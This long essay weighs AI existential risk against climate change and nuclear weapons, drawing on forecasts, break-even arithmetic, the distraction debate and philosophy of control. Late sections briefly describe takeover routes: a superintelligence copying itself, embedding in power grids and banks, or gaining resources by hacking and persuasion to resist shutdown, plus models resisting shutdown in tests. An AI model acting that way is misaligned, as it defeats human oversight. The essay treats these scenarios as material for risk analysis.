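Other forecasters with good records have given much higher numbers. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, as a commenter notes in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A takeover might not kill everyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's.

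In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because the second question covers only some of the ways AI could produce the outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the results, also cites research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were far lower among people who had first seen examples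 of improbable events. AI Impacts acknowledges that its respondents have no known skill at forecasting. It also didn't ask them about nuclear war or climate change.

Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that nobody at Anthropic yet had a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the 10% figure was his own estimate, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from existing models low. His estimate is more than three times the AI experts' median from the tournament, over a period about an eighth as long.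 Hubinger has seen systems that outsiders haven't. But he also chose his career partly because of what he believes about AI, as people who work on alignment generally do, so their estimates will tend to be higher than those of equally well-informed people elsewhere.

Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one, but people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate like a weather forecast. This criticism applies to Hubinger's number. Nobody can test it against a frequency, and we can't tell from the number alone whether he would have said 3% on another day.

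But the objection applies to low estimates too. The superforecasters' 0.38% is no more based on observed extinctions than Hubinger's 10% is, and neither is Newport's view that superintelligence is a fairy tale. Abbass himself wants governments to regulate AI, and his claim that the situation "is still controllable" is also a forecast, though it gives no percentage.

### The break-even probability

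How likely would an AI catastrophe have to be to match a harm that is already happening? Suppose a present harm kills *H* people a year and continues for *T* years. It then kills *H* × *T* people. An AI catastrophe that would kill all *N* people alive, and has probability *p* of happening in that time, has an expected toll of *p* × *N*. The two are equal when

*p* = *H* × *T* / *N*.

This value of *p* is the *break-even probability*. If the present harm kills three million people a year for 75 years, it kills 225 million in total. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the break-even probability is about 2.7%.

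The newest mortality figures change this only slightly, much less than the choice of harm does. Deaths from fossil-fuel pollution and heat deaths attributed to climate change total 3.24 million a year, or 240 million over the roughly 74 years left in the century. Dividing that by the about 8.3 billion people now alive gives a break-even probability of 2.9%.

| Present harm | Deaths a year | Break-even probability by 2100 |
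|---|---|---|
| Heat deaths attributed to climate change | 508,000 | 0.45% |
| Those deaths plus fossil-fuel air pollution | 3.24 million | 2.9% |
| All air pollution | 7.9 million | 7.0% |

The forecasts of the tournament's two groups put the expected death toll from AI on opposite sides of the middle row's 240 million. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be about 174 million. The AI experts' 3% chance of extinction alone gives 249 million, and their 9% chance of a lesser catastrophe adds at least 75 million, because each one would kill at least a tenth of humanity. So the expected-harm claim is true of fossil fuels if the superforecasters are right and false if the AI experts are. The two groups' records give little reason to prefer either.

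The superforecasters' medians imply at least 46 million expected deaths from AI, slightly more than the 38 million people heat would kill by 2100 at its current toll. This doesn't mean they rank AI above climate change alone, because the world is still getting hotter and heat accounts for only part of the climate's toll.

For Hubinger's estimate, *T* is ten years. Fossil fuels would kill about 32 million people in that time, which gives a break-even probability of 0.39%. His figure is more than 25 times as high. Even if it were ten times too high, the expected toll from AI would still be larger than that from fossil fuels.

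Anyone who says that fossil fuels have the larger expected toll is committed to a probability below about 3% for the rest of the century, even if they think all these percentages are worthless and would rather not do the calculation. That belief is respectable, but it needs reasons. "We can't know the probability" isn't one of them, because if we can't know it, we can't know that it is below 3%.

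The formula also assumes that the present harm stays constant. If deaths from fossil fuels fell steadily to zero by 2100, the break-even probability would halve to about 1.4%.

It also counts only people who are alive now, although extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. Counting future people makes the risk from AI larger. At the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction, it would equal the present dangers if we counted about 55 billion of them, which is a little over four centuries of births at the present rate of roughly 130 million a year. Philosophers disagree about whether to count them. Ord thinks that losing humanity's future would be the worst part of an extinction. Others hold that never being born harms nobody, so they can count only the 8.3 billion people alive now.

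The priority claim depends on how much of each harm another unit of effort would prevent. Suppose a given sum of money would prevent a fraction *a* of the deaths from the present harm, or remove a fraction *b* of the risk from AI. The two uses of the money are equally good when *p* = (*a*/*b*) × *H* × *T* / *N*. If the money would do ten times as much, proportionally, against pollution as against AI, the break-even probability rises from 2.9% to 29%, which is higher than most of the forecasts above. If it would do ten times as much against AI, the break-even probability falls to 0.29%, which is lower than even the superforecasters' extinction forecast. Nobody has measured *b* or has a good way to measure it.

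The weakest part of the calculation is still *p*. Somebody who can't decide between 0.38% and 10% should use an average weighted by how plausible each seems, and that average passes 2.9% once 10% gets a weight of about a quarter. Defenders of AI safety work can reasonably say that being fairly sure the sceptics are right isn't enough. But the same arithmetic lets an alarming number dominate the result even if little evidence supports it. If Hubinger had written 50%, a weight of about 5% would have been enough. This is a better reason to be wary of such numbers than the complaint that they are unscientific, and it applies most strongly to estimates from a single person.

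### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think that discussing AI catastrophe does damage whatever its probability. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. They called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering", in a passage quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The philosopher Torben Swoboda and his co-authors set out the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, under the name "the Distraction Argument":

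1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and push for self-regulation. AI companies frame the discussion around future risks. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future developments.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
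3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each supposed effect of talk about existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the concern about existential risk. Executives also dominated policy discussions in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played down risks. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted to steer the conversation towards future risks.

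Legislation provides more direct evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Concern about catastrophe was not crowding out attention to present harms in the state where most of the leading companies are based. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks in 2025, but within weeks he also signed one on companion chatbots, after reports of suicides among teenagers.

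Swoboda and his co-authors also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum and rules against current harms can reduce future ones. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from a model's training data might do nothing about existential risk. They find the claims of distraction largely unsupported, which is fair. This is weaker than finding them false, since for several of the effects they show only that nobody has demonstrated the cause. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

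They rely a good deal on Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. In 2023, after a spring of heavy news coverage of existential risk, he looked for evidence of distraction and collected five lines of it.

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British AI Safety Summit in November gave three of its four roundtables on risk to subjects connected with existential risk, which Grunewald counted as some evidence of crowding out.
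- **Searches.** People searched Google for well-known critics of present AI harms about as much as before, or more. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
- **Followers.** Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of coverage.
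- **Funding.** The Ford and MacArthur foundations went on making grants to organisations that work on present harms, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work.
- **Climate change.** Attention to future warming does not seem to have made countries neglect the air pollution that already kills people, though Grunewald admitted that pollution might have fallen faster without it.

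Grunewald thought each strand of evidence weak and the five together fairly convincing. They are less independent than that suggests, because interest in everything to do with AI shot up in 2023. That would have brought critics of present harms more searches, followers and money even if fear of extinction was drawing some away. A rising trend therefore doesn't show how much attention they would have received that year without the warnings, which is what we would need to know. Grunewald came to doubt that distraction was worth arguing about. People who think the risk of extinction is negligible will regard any attention to it as a waste, unlike people who put it at 10%, so the real disagreement is about how large the risks are.

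An experiment avoids the problem of the rising trend because researchers decide who sees the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real news in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large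 their impact would be.

As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms should have fallen. They rose instead, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

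One result suggests the opposite. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a rise of 0.11 points, with a P value of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval implied by those two figures is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

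In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise concluded that lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raise public concern more than extinction does. Not all specialists worry most about existential risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the three AI risks that most worried each of 272 experts for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%) were about level.

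None of this covers present dangers other than AI. In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers worried that making extinction by AI a global priority would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Grunewald's first four strands are only about AI harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other societal issues were, but their article discusses only the answers about AI. There is hardly any evidence for or against the claim that AI risk distracts from dangers outside AI, which is the version of the distraction claim that matters most for comparing AI with nuclear weapons and the climate.

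Ratings of concern are also a poor guide to budgets and laws. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a legislature can't spend the same day on two bills. A few thousand officials, funders and editors make such choices, and they have followed the subject for years, so they are unlikely to react like volunteers who have just read five headlines. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

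At least one institution has made the trade-off openly. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. But this case is hard to interpret, because the new priorities included fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms. To tell whether people who suffer from biased systems lost anything, one would have to find out whether another public body took up the work on bias, and with how much money.

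## What it means to be unable to control something

According to the reply, people could control climate change and nuclear weapons but don't, whereas they may be unable to control an advanced AI system. This argument depends heavily on what "could" and "unable" mean, and loose definitions can settle it too easily for either side. If "unable" covers anything humanity keeps failing to do, climate change is already beyond control and AI adds nothing new. But if people can do anything the laws of physics allow, AI is controllable too, because no law of physics forces anyone to build it.

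### Trying and succeeding

Most philosophical theories of ability connect what people can do with what they would do if they tried. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) treats as standard, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. David Hume wrote similarly in 1748 that liberty belongs to everyone "who is not a prisoner and in chains." This account explains why a seated woman can stand up even though she stays seated, and why a prisoner can't leave his cell however hard he pushes at the door.

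But a single success or failure doesn't settle whether someone is able to do something. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, though she is able to sink putts like that. In an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life without having the ability to hit it. The political philosopher David Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, allows for both cases by saying that a person can do something if, "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed." On this definition, a good record does not prove control. States have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but we can't tell from that alone whether they are able to avoid it or have been lucky.

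Keith Lehrer raised a harder problem for the conditional account in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls and having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since the bowl is within reach and his hand works, but his aversion prevents him from choosing to. The conditional account implies that he is able to take one, and most people would say he isn't.

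Christopher Peacocke tried to repair the account by adding that the person's trying must be a close possibility, meaning one that we can't safely rely on not happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which someone's aversion to the candy is a passing mood. She could easily have been in a different mood, so her trying is a close possibility, but she still can't take the candy while the mood lasts. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) finds that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, have some of the same problems.

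The claim that "people would stop burning carbon if they chose to" has the same form as the claim about the candy, so the same difficulty applies. Even if it is true, a critic can ask whether people are able to choose to stop.

### The tap, the restaurant and the dog

Whether a danger can be controlled also depends on whether we mean by one member of a group or by the whole group. Suppose that ten states each run a dangerous programme, and that the danger ends only if all ten give it up. No state can end the danger alone, but the ten can end it together. A minister who says "we can't stop this" is therefore right if she means her own country, but wrong if she means all ten.

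A group can be able to do something and still be unlikely to do it. If each of the ten states has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Under Estlund's definition, the group would still be able to stop, because a state that breaks its promise has given up trying. Anyone planning around the treaty would care more about the 35% chance than about whether the group is able to stop.

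Three everyday examples separate the possibilities.

- *Able but unwilling.* A man has a dripping tap, a new washer and a spanner, and he never gets round to the repair.
- *Able only together.* In a crowded restaurant, everyone talks loudly in order to be heard over everyone else. A guest who lowers her voice can't make the room quieter and only makes herself harder to hear. If all the guests lowered their voices, they could talk comfortably.
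- *Unable whatever anyone wants.* An old dog is dying of kidney failure. The owners would pay for any treatment and the vet would gladly give it, but none exists that would save the dog.

The tap and the restaurant noise are uncontrolled, while the dog's illness is uncontrollable. Nagging might get the tap fixed, but the noise needs something that affects all the guests at once, such as a manager turning the music down. The illness needs a medical discovery, and nobody can be sure of making one in time.

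Hinton's contrast between the climate and AI is between a process people could control but don't and one they are unable to control. It leaves out collective action problems, in which a group could solve a problem together but each member has reason not to act alone. Part of what looks like a lack of will on climate is a problem of this kind, since many governments would cut emissions faster if they trusted others to do the same. But part of it is a lack of will, since some cheap measures would benefit a country even if no other country took them.

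Groups can also lack the means to act together. Philosophers say that a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, which she would have if she were standing at the service line with a racket and a ball. Similarly, ten states with a treaty, inspectors and an agreed penalty for cheating have the specific ability to stop a process together. Without these, they have at most the general ability. Saying "they could stop if they wanted to" then overstates their position, because they would have to build the institutions first.

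### When people can't bring themselves to act

Political philosophers have argued about a version of Lehrer's problem, because many people reject demanding theories of justice by saying humans are too selfish to live by them. Estlund distinguishes between saying that people won't do what justice requires, that they can't do it, and that they can't bring themselves to do it. He grants that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, but he denies that being unable to bring oneself to act is an excuse.

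Estlund's example is a man called Bill, whose case Southwood retells in *The Relevance of Human Nature*. Bill pleads that he has no duty to stop dumping his garbage because he can't bring himself to stop. He has no phobia or compulsion and is merely selfish. Estlund thinks that Bill is able to stop, and that his selfishness is a fault that doesn't exempt him from the duty. In a later article, Estlund imagines a line of people behind Bill, each with the same plea. If the plea doesn't excuse Bill, it doesn't excuse the next person, and it still wouldn't excuse anyone if the line contained the whole human race. David Wiens has challenged the step from Bill's motives to his abilities, and Estlund defends it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

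Governments and oil companies that won't give up fossil fuels resemble Bill more than they resemble Lehrer with his candy. No phobia prevents them from giving up fossil fuels. They have considered what they would lose and decided against it, and their unwillingness alone does not make the climate uncontrollable. Some groups are closer to Lehrer's case. A parliament in which several factions can each block any law may be unable to decide on anything, even if most members want the same thing.

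Estlund asks what people owe one another, not what will happen. He accepts that a proposal for new institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. He illustrates the difference between what people ought to do and what they will do with Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor ought to accept a book review and write it, but if he accepts, he will put it off forever. Many people think he therefore ought to turn it down. If they are right, it can be true that he ought to accept and write the review but not true that he ought to accept it.

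The same reasoning applies to technology. Suppose a country ought to develop powerful AI and regulate it strictly. If it won't regulate the AI, it doesn't follow that it ought to develop it. So people's unwillingness to carry out part of a plan can be a good reason to change the plan, even when it doesn't excuse them.

Unwillingness also depends on circumstances. Estlund points out that threats and incentives often change what people can bring themselves to do, though some threats would be too oppressive to use. An electricity company that can't bring itself to close a coal plant at one carbon price may close it at a higher one.

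Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), treat this as a matter of degree. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as poverty, bad institutions or a hostile culture, make people less likely to succeed if they try, and they can weaken over time. Replacing fossil fuels faces only soft constraints, though some are severe. If controlling a superintelligence faces a hard constraint, no treaty or tax could remove it. If it faces only soft ones, including ignorance, then AI and the climate differ only in degree, and anyone making the reply has to show that the difference is large.

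### Control as setting and achieving goals

Controlling a process takes more than a single action, because the process keeps changing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who warn about loss of control rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wins a lottery without cheating hasn't controlled it either, because she couldn't win reliably.

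They give four conditions for being in control, and a heated office shows how these work.

1. **Goals.** Someone has to set a goal, such as keeping the office at about 20°C, and be able to change it when circumstances change.
2. **A control loop.** The system has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, over and over. A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off.
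3. **Requisite variety.** The system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. The heater must cope with a blizzard as well as a mild day, and a thermostat that took one reading a year would be useless however strong the heater was. The idea comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby.
4. **Aligned goals.** The parts of a system must not work against one another. A delivery company can't steer its drivers' every move, so it pays bonuses and sets rules that give them reason to deliver on time.

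The third condition shows most clearly where unwillingness fits in. Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do. A heater may be strong enough for a blizzard, but someone may have set it never to run at full power. Only effective variety counts towards control, so people with that heater have no more control over the temperature than people whose heater is too small.

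In these terms, an inability like the vet's is a lack of intrinsic variety. Unwillingness means the capacity exists but nobody uses it, or nobody sets the goal. In the restaurant, the guests' goals conflict and they have no way to agree on a shared goal.

By this definition, humanity does not control the climate, and a sceptic can fairly say that people have lost control of things before. But the reply to the sceptic is about the difference between not controlling something and being unable to control it, and it still holds under the new definition. If a room is cold because the heater is set low, someone only needs to turn a knob, but if the heater is too small, it needs replacing.

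Chin and colleagues also argue that loss of control predates superintelligence and that the potential for it has "existed for a long time." They define control by whether people achieve their goals rather than whether machines obey, so people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If AI-generated evidence floods the courts, judges may become unable to decide cases properly, even though no AI system has taken over a court. Workers who rely on AI for years may lose the skills they would need to manage without it. They also mention the Dutch system that wrongly flagged benefit claimants for fraud, and the Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount against company policy.

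This gives the nothing-new claim some support, because several dangers from AI are continuous with familiar ones. But the definition covers a very wide range of cases. An airline that loses control of its discounts can switch the chatbot off, apologize and pay the customer. If people lost all ability to correct a system, they could do nothing comparable. Recoverable failures, however many there are, don't show whether an unrecoverable one is possible.

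The definition also weakens the reply's assumption that an AI system nobody can control is in itself a disaster. People might be unable to control the system and still control what they care about, such as the food supply, much as a gardener can't control the neighbour's cat but can put a net over the seedlings. It would be a disaster if the system also had the power, and some tendency, to stop people from getting what they need.

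### The victims of a settled refusal

Someone who loses her home to the sea may not care whether governments were unable to cut emissions or merely unwilling. If they are never going to cut them, the distinction seems to have no practical importance.

This objection is correct about the expected-harm claim. The probability and size of a disaster don't depend on why nobody prevented it. A million deaths are equally bad whether or not people could have prevented them.

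The distinction still matters for long-term predictions. Refusals depend on prices, elections and what other countries do, all of which can change, so we can infer a good deal about the next five years from thirty years of refusal, but much less about the next two hundred. Knowledge can change too, and a control problem that nobody can solve today may be solvable in ten years. But an uncontrollable AI system might do its damage before anyone found the solution, or prevent people from using it.

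Whether a refusal can be treated as an inability also depends on who is asking. Peacocke's test was whether we can safely rely on something not happening. A family on a low-lying island would be unwise to rely on every large country cutting its emissions in time, so for its own plans it can treat those countries as unable to do so, and it should build a sea wall or move. But a minister in one of those countries would be wrong to say that cutting emissions is impossible because her government won't do it, since her government could decide otherwise. Governments deciding together what to do about AI would make the same mistake if they treated their own competition as something they couldn't change.

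### Did anyone ever control technology?

Another objection is that humanity has no control to lose. Edward Lee (2021) makes this objection in *Are We Losing Control?*, drawing on some forty years of writing software. He used to think of his programs as his own deliberate creations and now calls that belief "digital creationism". He argues that programmers mostly copy and adapt what others have made, and users decide what survives. He compares this with the French philosopher Alain's observation that builders in Brittany copied the fishing boats that came back, so in a sense the sea designed them. Lee suggests that teenagers may similarly have done more than engineers to shape Facebook.

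He concludes that people are not losing control, because "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He finds the idea of 7.8 billion people jointly controlling anything absurd. He thinks laws have done little better, since privacy rules have mainly produced small print and pop-ups. In his view, the most we can hope for is to nudge technology in a better direction, though he adds that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker.

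That last concession is larger than Lee seems to think. Someone who can reliably bring a supertanker to the right harbour by nudging it controls the ship. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who reject talk of control and recommend observing complex systems and shaping the conditions in which they operate. That is very close to how the delivery company controls its drivers. Even if people can only nudge a system, they can still lose that influence.

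Control also doesn't require all of humanity to decide together. The Apollo programme put people on the moon with up to 400,000 workers, most of whom had no say in the goal. A few governments could similarly set limits for AI companies, though whether they would succeed is a separate question. Lee's example of privacy laws shows that some rules fail, which is a good reason to be modest about what new ones can achieve, but the failure of a few weak laws doesn't show that strong ones would fail too.

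Langdon Winner develops the objection in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He suspected that an advanced technological society imposes certain requirements on whoever holds power, so he proposed asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" (quoted in *Reframing Technocracy*). He described how people gradually commit to large technical systems without noticing how hard it will be to get out, which he called "technological drift" (according to Cyborgology). People also adjust their aims to suit their tools, which he called "reverse adaptation" (according to Mars Hill Audio).

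*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, a 2019 essay, gives a military example. Armies adopt information technology to decentralize, but then generals can't resist commanding corporals by video link. Fighting speeds up until humans can't follow it, and analysts conclude that machines must make more of the decisions. People do all this themselves, without any hostile AI, but the result looks as though one were manipulating the army into giving it power.

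Winner's argument seriously challenges the conditional account. If technology shapes what people want, the claim that they would stop if they tried may be true but useless, just as it is useless to tell Lehrer that he would get the candy if he reached for it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people would be losing the ability to set their own goals, and more powerful tools would not restore it.

However, a changed want does not necessarily leave someone unable to choose otherwise, as a phobia might. A man who came to love driving because his city was full of roads can still vote for a tram. How often societies have given up a technology they depended on is a historical question. Even if they never have, that would not be reassuring about AI, because people who failed to control machines with no plans of their own would have little reason to expect to control machines that make plans.

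### Does it all come down to human failings?

The Argument from Human Frailty came up earlier as a case for putting likely harms before unlikely ones. In full, it is also an argument about control, because it implies that every danger from AI is at bottom a failure of people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets it out in steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

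1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. People have good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.
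6. So there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

Frailty here includes ignorance and carelessness as well as greed, and organisations can be frail too. A developer may overlook bad training data, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may serve the wrong interests.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt step 5, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings are dangerous. They also question step 1, because researchers working separately could each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous once somebody combined their results. A defender could reply that combining the results without enough care is also a human frailty. But if every technological harm counts as human frailty, step 1 becomes trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do.

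They also point out that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough, which reverses the argument. Suppose the danger comes from the limits of human attention, and no amount of training would allow people to check everything an advanced system does. The cause would then be a human failing, but people would be unable to fix it rather than unwilling, so asking them to try harder would help no more than asking the vet to.

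Another problem with step 2 is that removing the cause of something doesn't always stop it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in the Australian state of Victoria, released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. Without that decision, and others like it, Australia would have had no rabbit plague. But once the rabbits had spread, no longer releasing them wasn't enough to get rid of them. Australians tried fences, poison and eventually viruses, and the rabbits are still there. An AI disaster could likewise begin with an ordinary human mistake and continue after everyone had recognized the mistake. Reducing frailty would then help only before the mistake was made.

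So the argument supports working on human failings early, and few people who worry about superintelligence would oppose that. It doesn't show that AI systems will stay controllable if those efforts fail.

### AI systems and AI development

Austin could have kept his rabbits in their hutches, even though nobody could later control the rabbits of Australia. "AI cannot be controlled" can likewise mean two things: that nobody could correct or shut down a certain kind of AI system once it was running, or that nobody could stop companies and governments from building one. Evidence for either claim is not automatically evidence for the other. A company might have been free not to build a model that resists being shut down in a test, and companies could race one another to build models that obey them.

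People often move between the two claims without noticing. The psychologist Steven Pinker answers the prospect of an all-powerful malevolent computer with "don't build one", which concerns controlling development. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, thought people would notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off, which concerns controlling the systems themselves. Swoboda and colleagues treat both as versions of one argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still intervene, and they judge the checkpoints before superintelligence arrives separately from those after it.

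Swoboda and colleagues consider the later ones unpromising because a superintelligence could copy itself to many places, or embed itself in power grids and banks so that shutting it down would be ruinous. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that it would need humans to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it could get what it needed by hacking, trading or persuading people. This is plausible because they define a superintelligence as far better than humans at planning and persuasion. But a system that fell well short of that definition might fail at any of these things, so the conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to every dangerous AI.

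The checkpoint before superintelligence looks better to them, but it requires people to recognize a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. Agreement is the restaurant problem. None of the leading companies joined the pause that an open letter called for in 2023, but that was one voluntary request, and their competitors were carrying on. It doesn't show that governments couldn't make them stop. Recognition is harder to classify, because new abilities sometimes appear in models unexpectedly and developers still understand little of what happens inside them. If people can't tell that a system would be dangerous, they can't choose to stop before building it, however willing they are, so even controlling development may involve some inability.

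If people can control development but not the systems, Hinton's contrast has the gap noted earlier, because AI too has a known remedy. If people can control neither, his contrast fully holds. If they can control the systems but not development, the main danger is what the owners will do with systems that obey them, a danger closer to the history of nuclear weapons.

Even where climate change and uncontrollable AI both have a known remedy, partial success helps far more with climate change. Suppose that ten states each emit a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide, and nine of them stop. Emissions fall by 90%, and the planet warms far more slowly. Now suppose that nine of the ten refrain from building an uncontrollable AI system, and the tenth builds one. If one such system is enough to cause the disaster, the other nine states have only delayed it.

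## Have nuclear weapons, climate change and democratic decline been beyond control?

Hinton's contrast depends on people being able to control the older dangers by means they already understand, and history partly supports this. Since the 1980s governments have dismantled most of the world's nuclear warheads and almost ended the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and voters in several countries have removed leaders who were undermining democracy. But nobody can call back a missile in flight or quickly regrow an ice sheet, so whether people can control these dangers depends a lot on when they try.

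### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count kept up to date for the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83%, from about 70,300 at the peak in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Most of the fall happened in the 1990s.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, but it only restrained the growth of their arsenals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, START I, signed in 1991, differed from the talks of the 1970s because it reduced the number of long-range weapons. Some large cuts were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev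 each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. South Africa secretly dismantled its six bombs at about the same time, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

The treaties may deserve less credit than they usually get. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and neither side had much use for tens of thousands of warheads, so the treaties could be seen as recording what both governments already wanted. START I limited missiles, bombers and the warheads they carried, but did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. But wanting fewer weapons isn't enough for a state that fears its rival will secretly keep more. Inspections and data exchanges let each side check on the other, which made it safer for both to reduce their weapons.

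Those checks have now ended. New START, the last arms control treaty between the two countries, allowed each of them 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a treaty that included China.

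China has about 620 warheads, and its government says that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, should make substantial cuts first. The three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, objects that no negotiations are under way in any format and that a similar dialogue among five nuclear powers has produced no tangible results since 2010.

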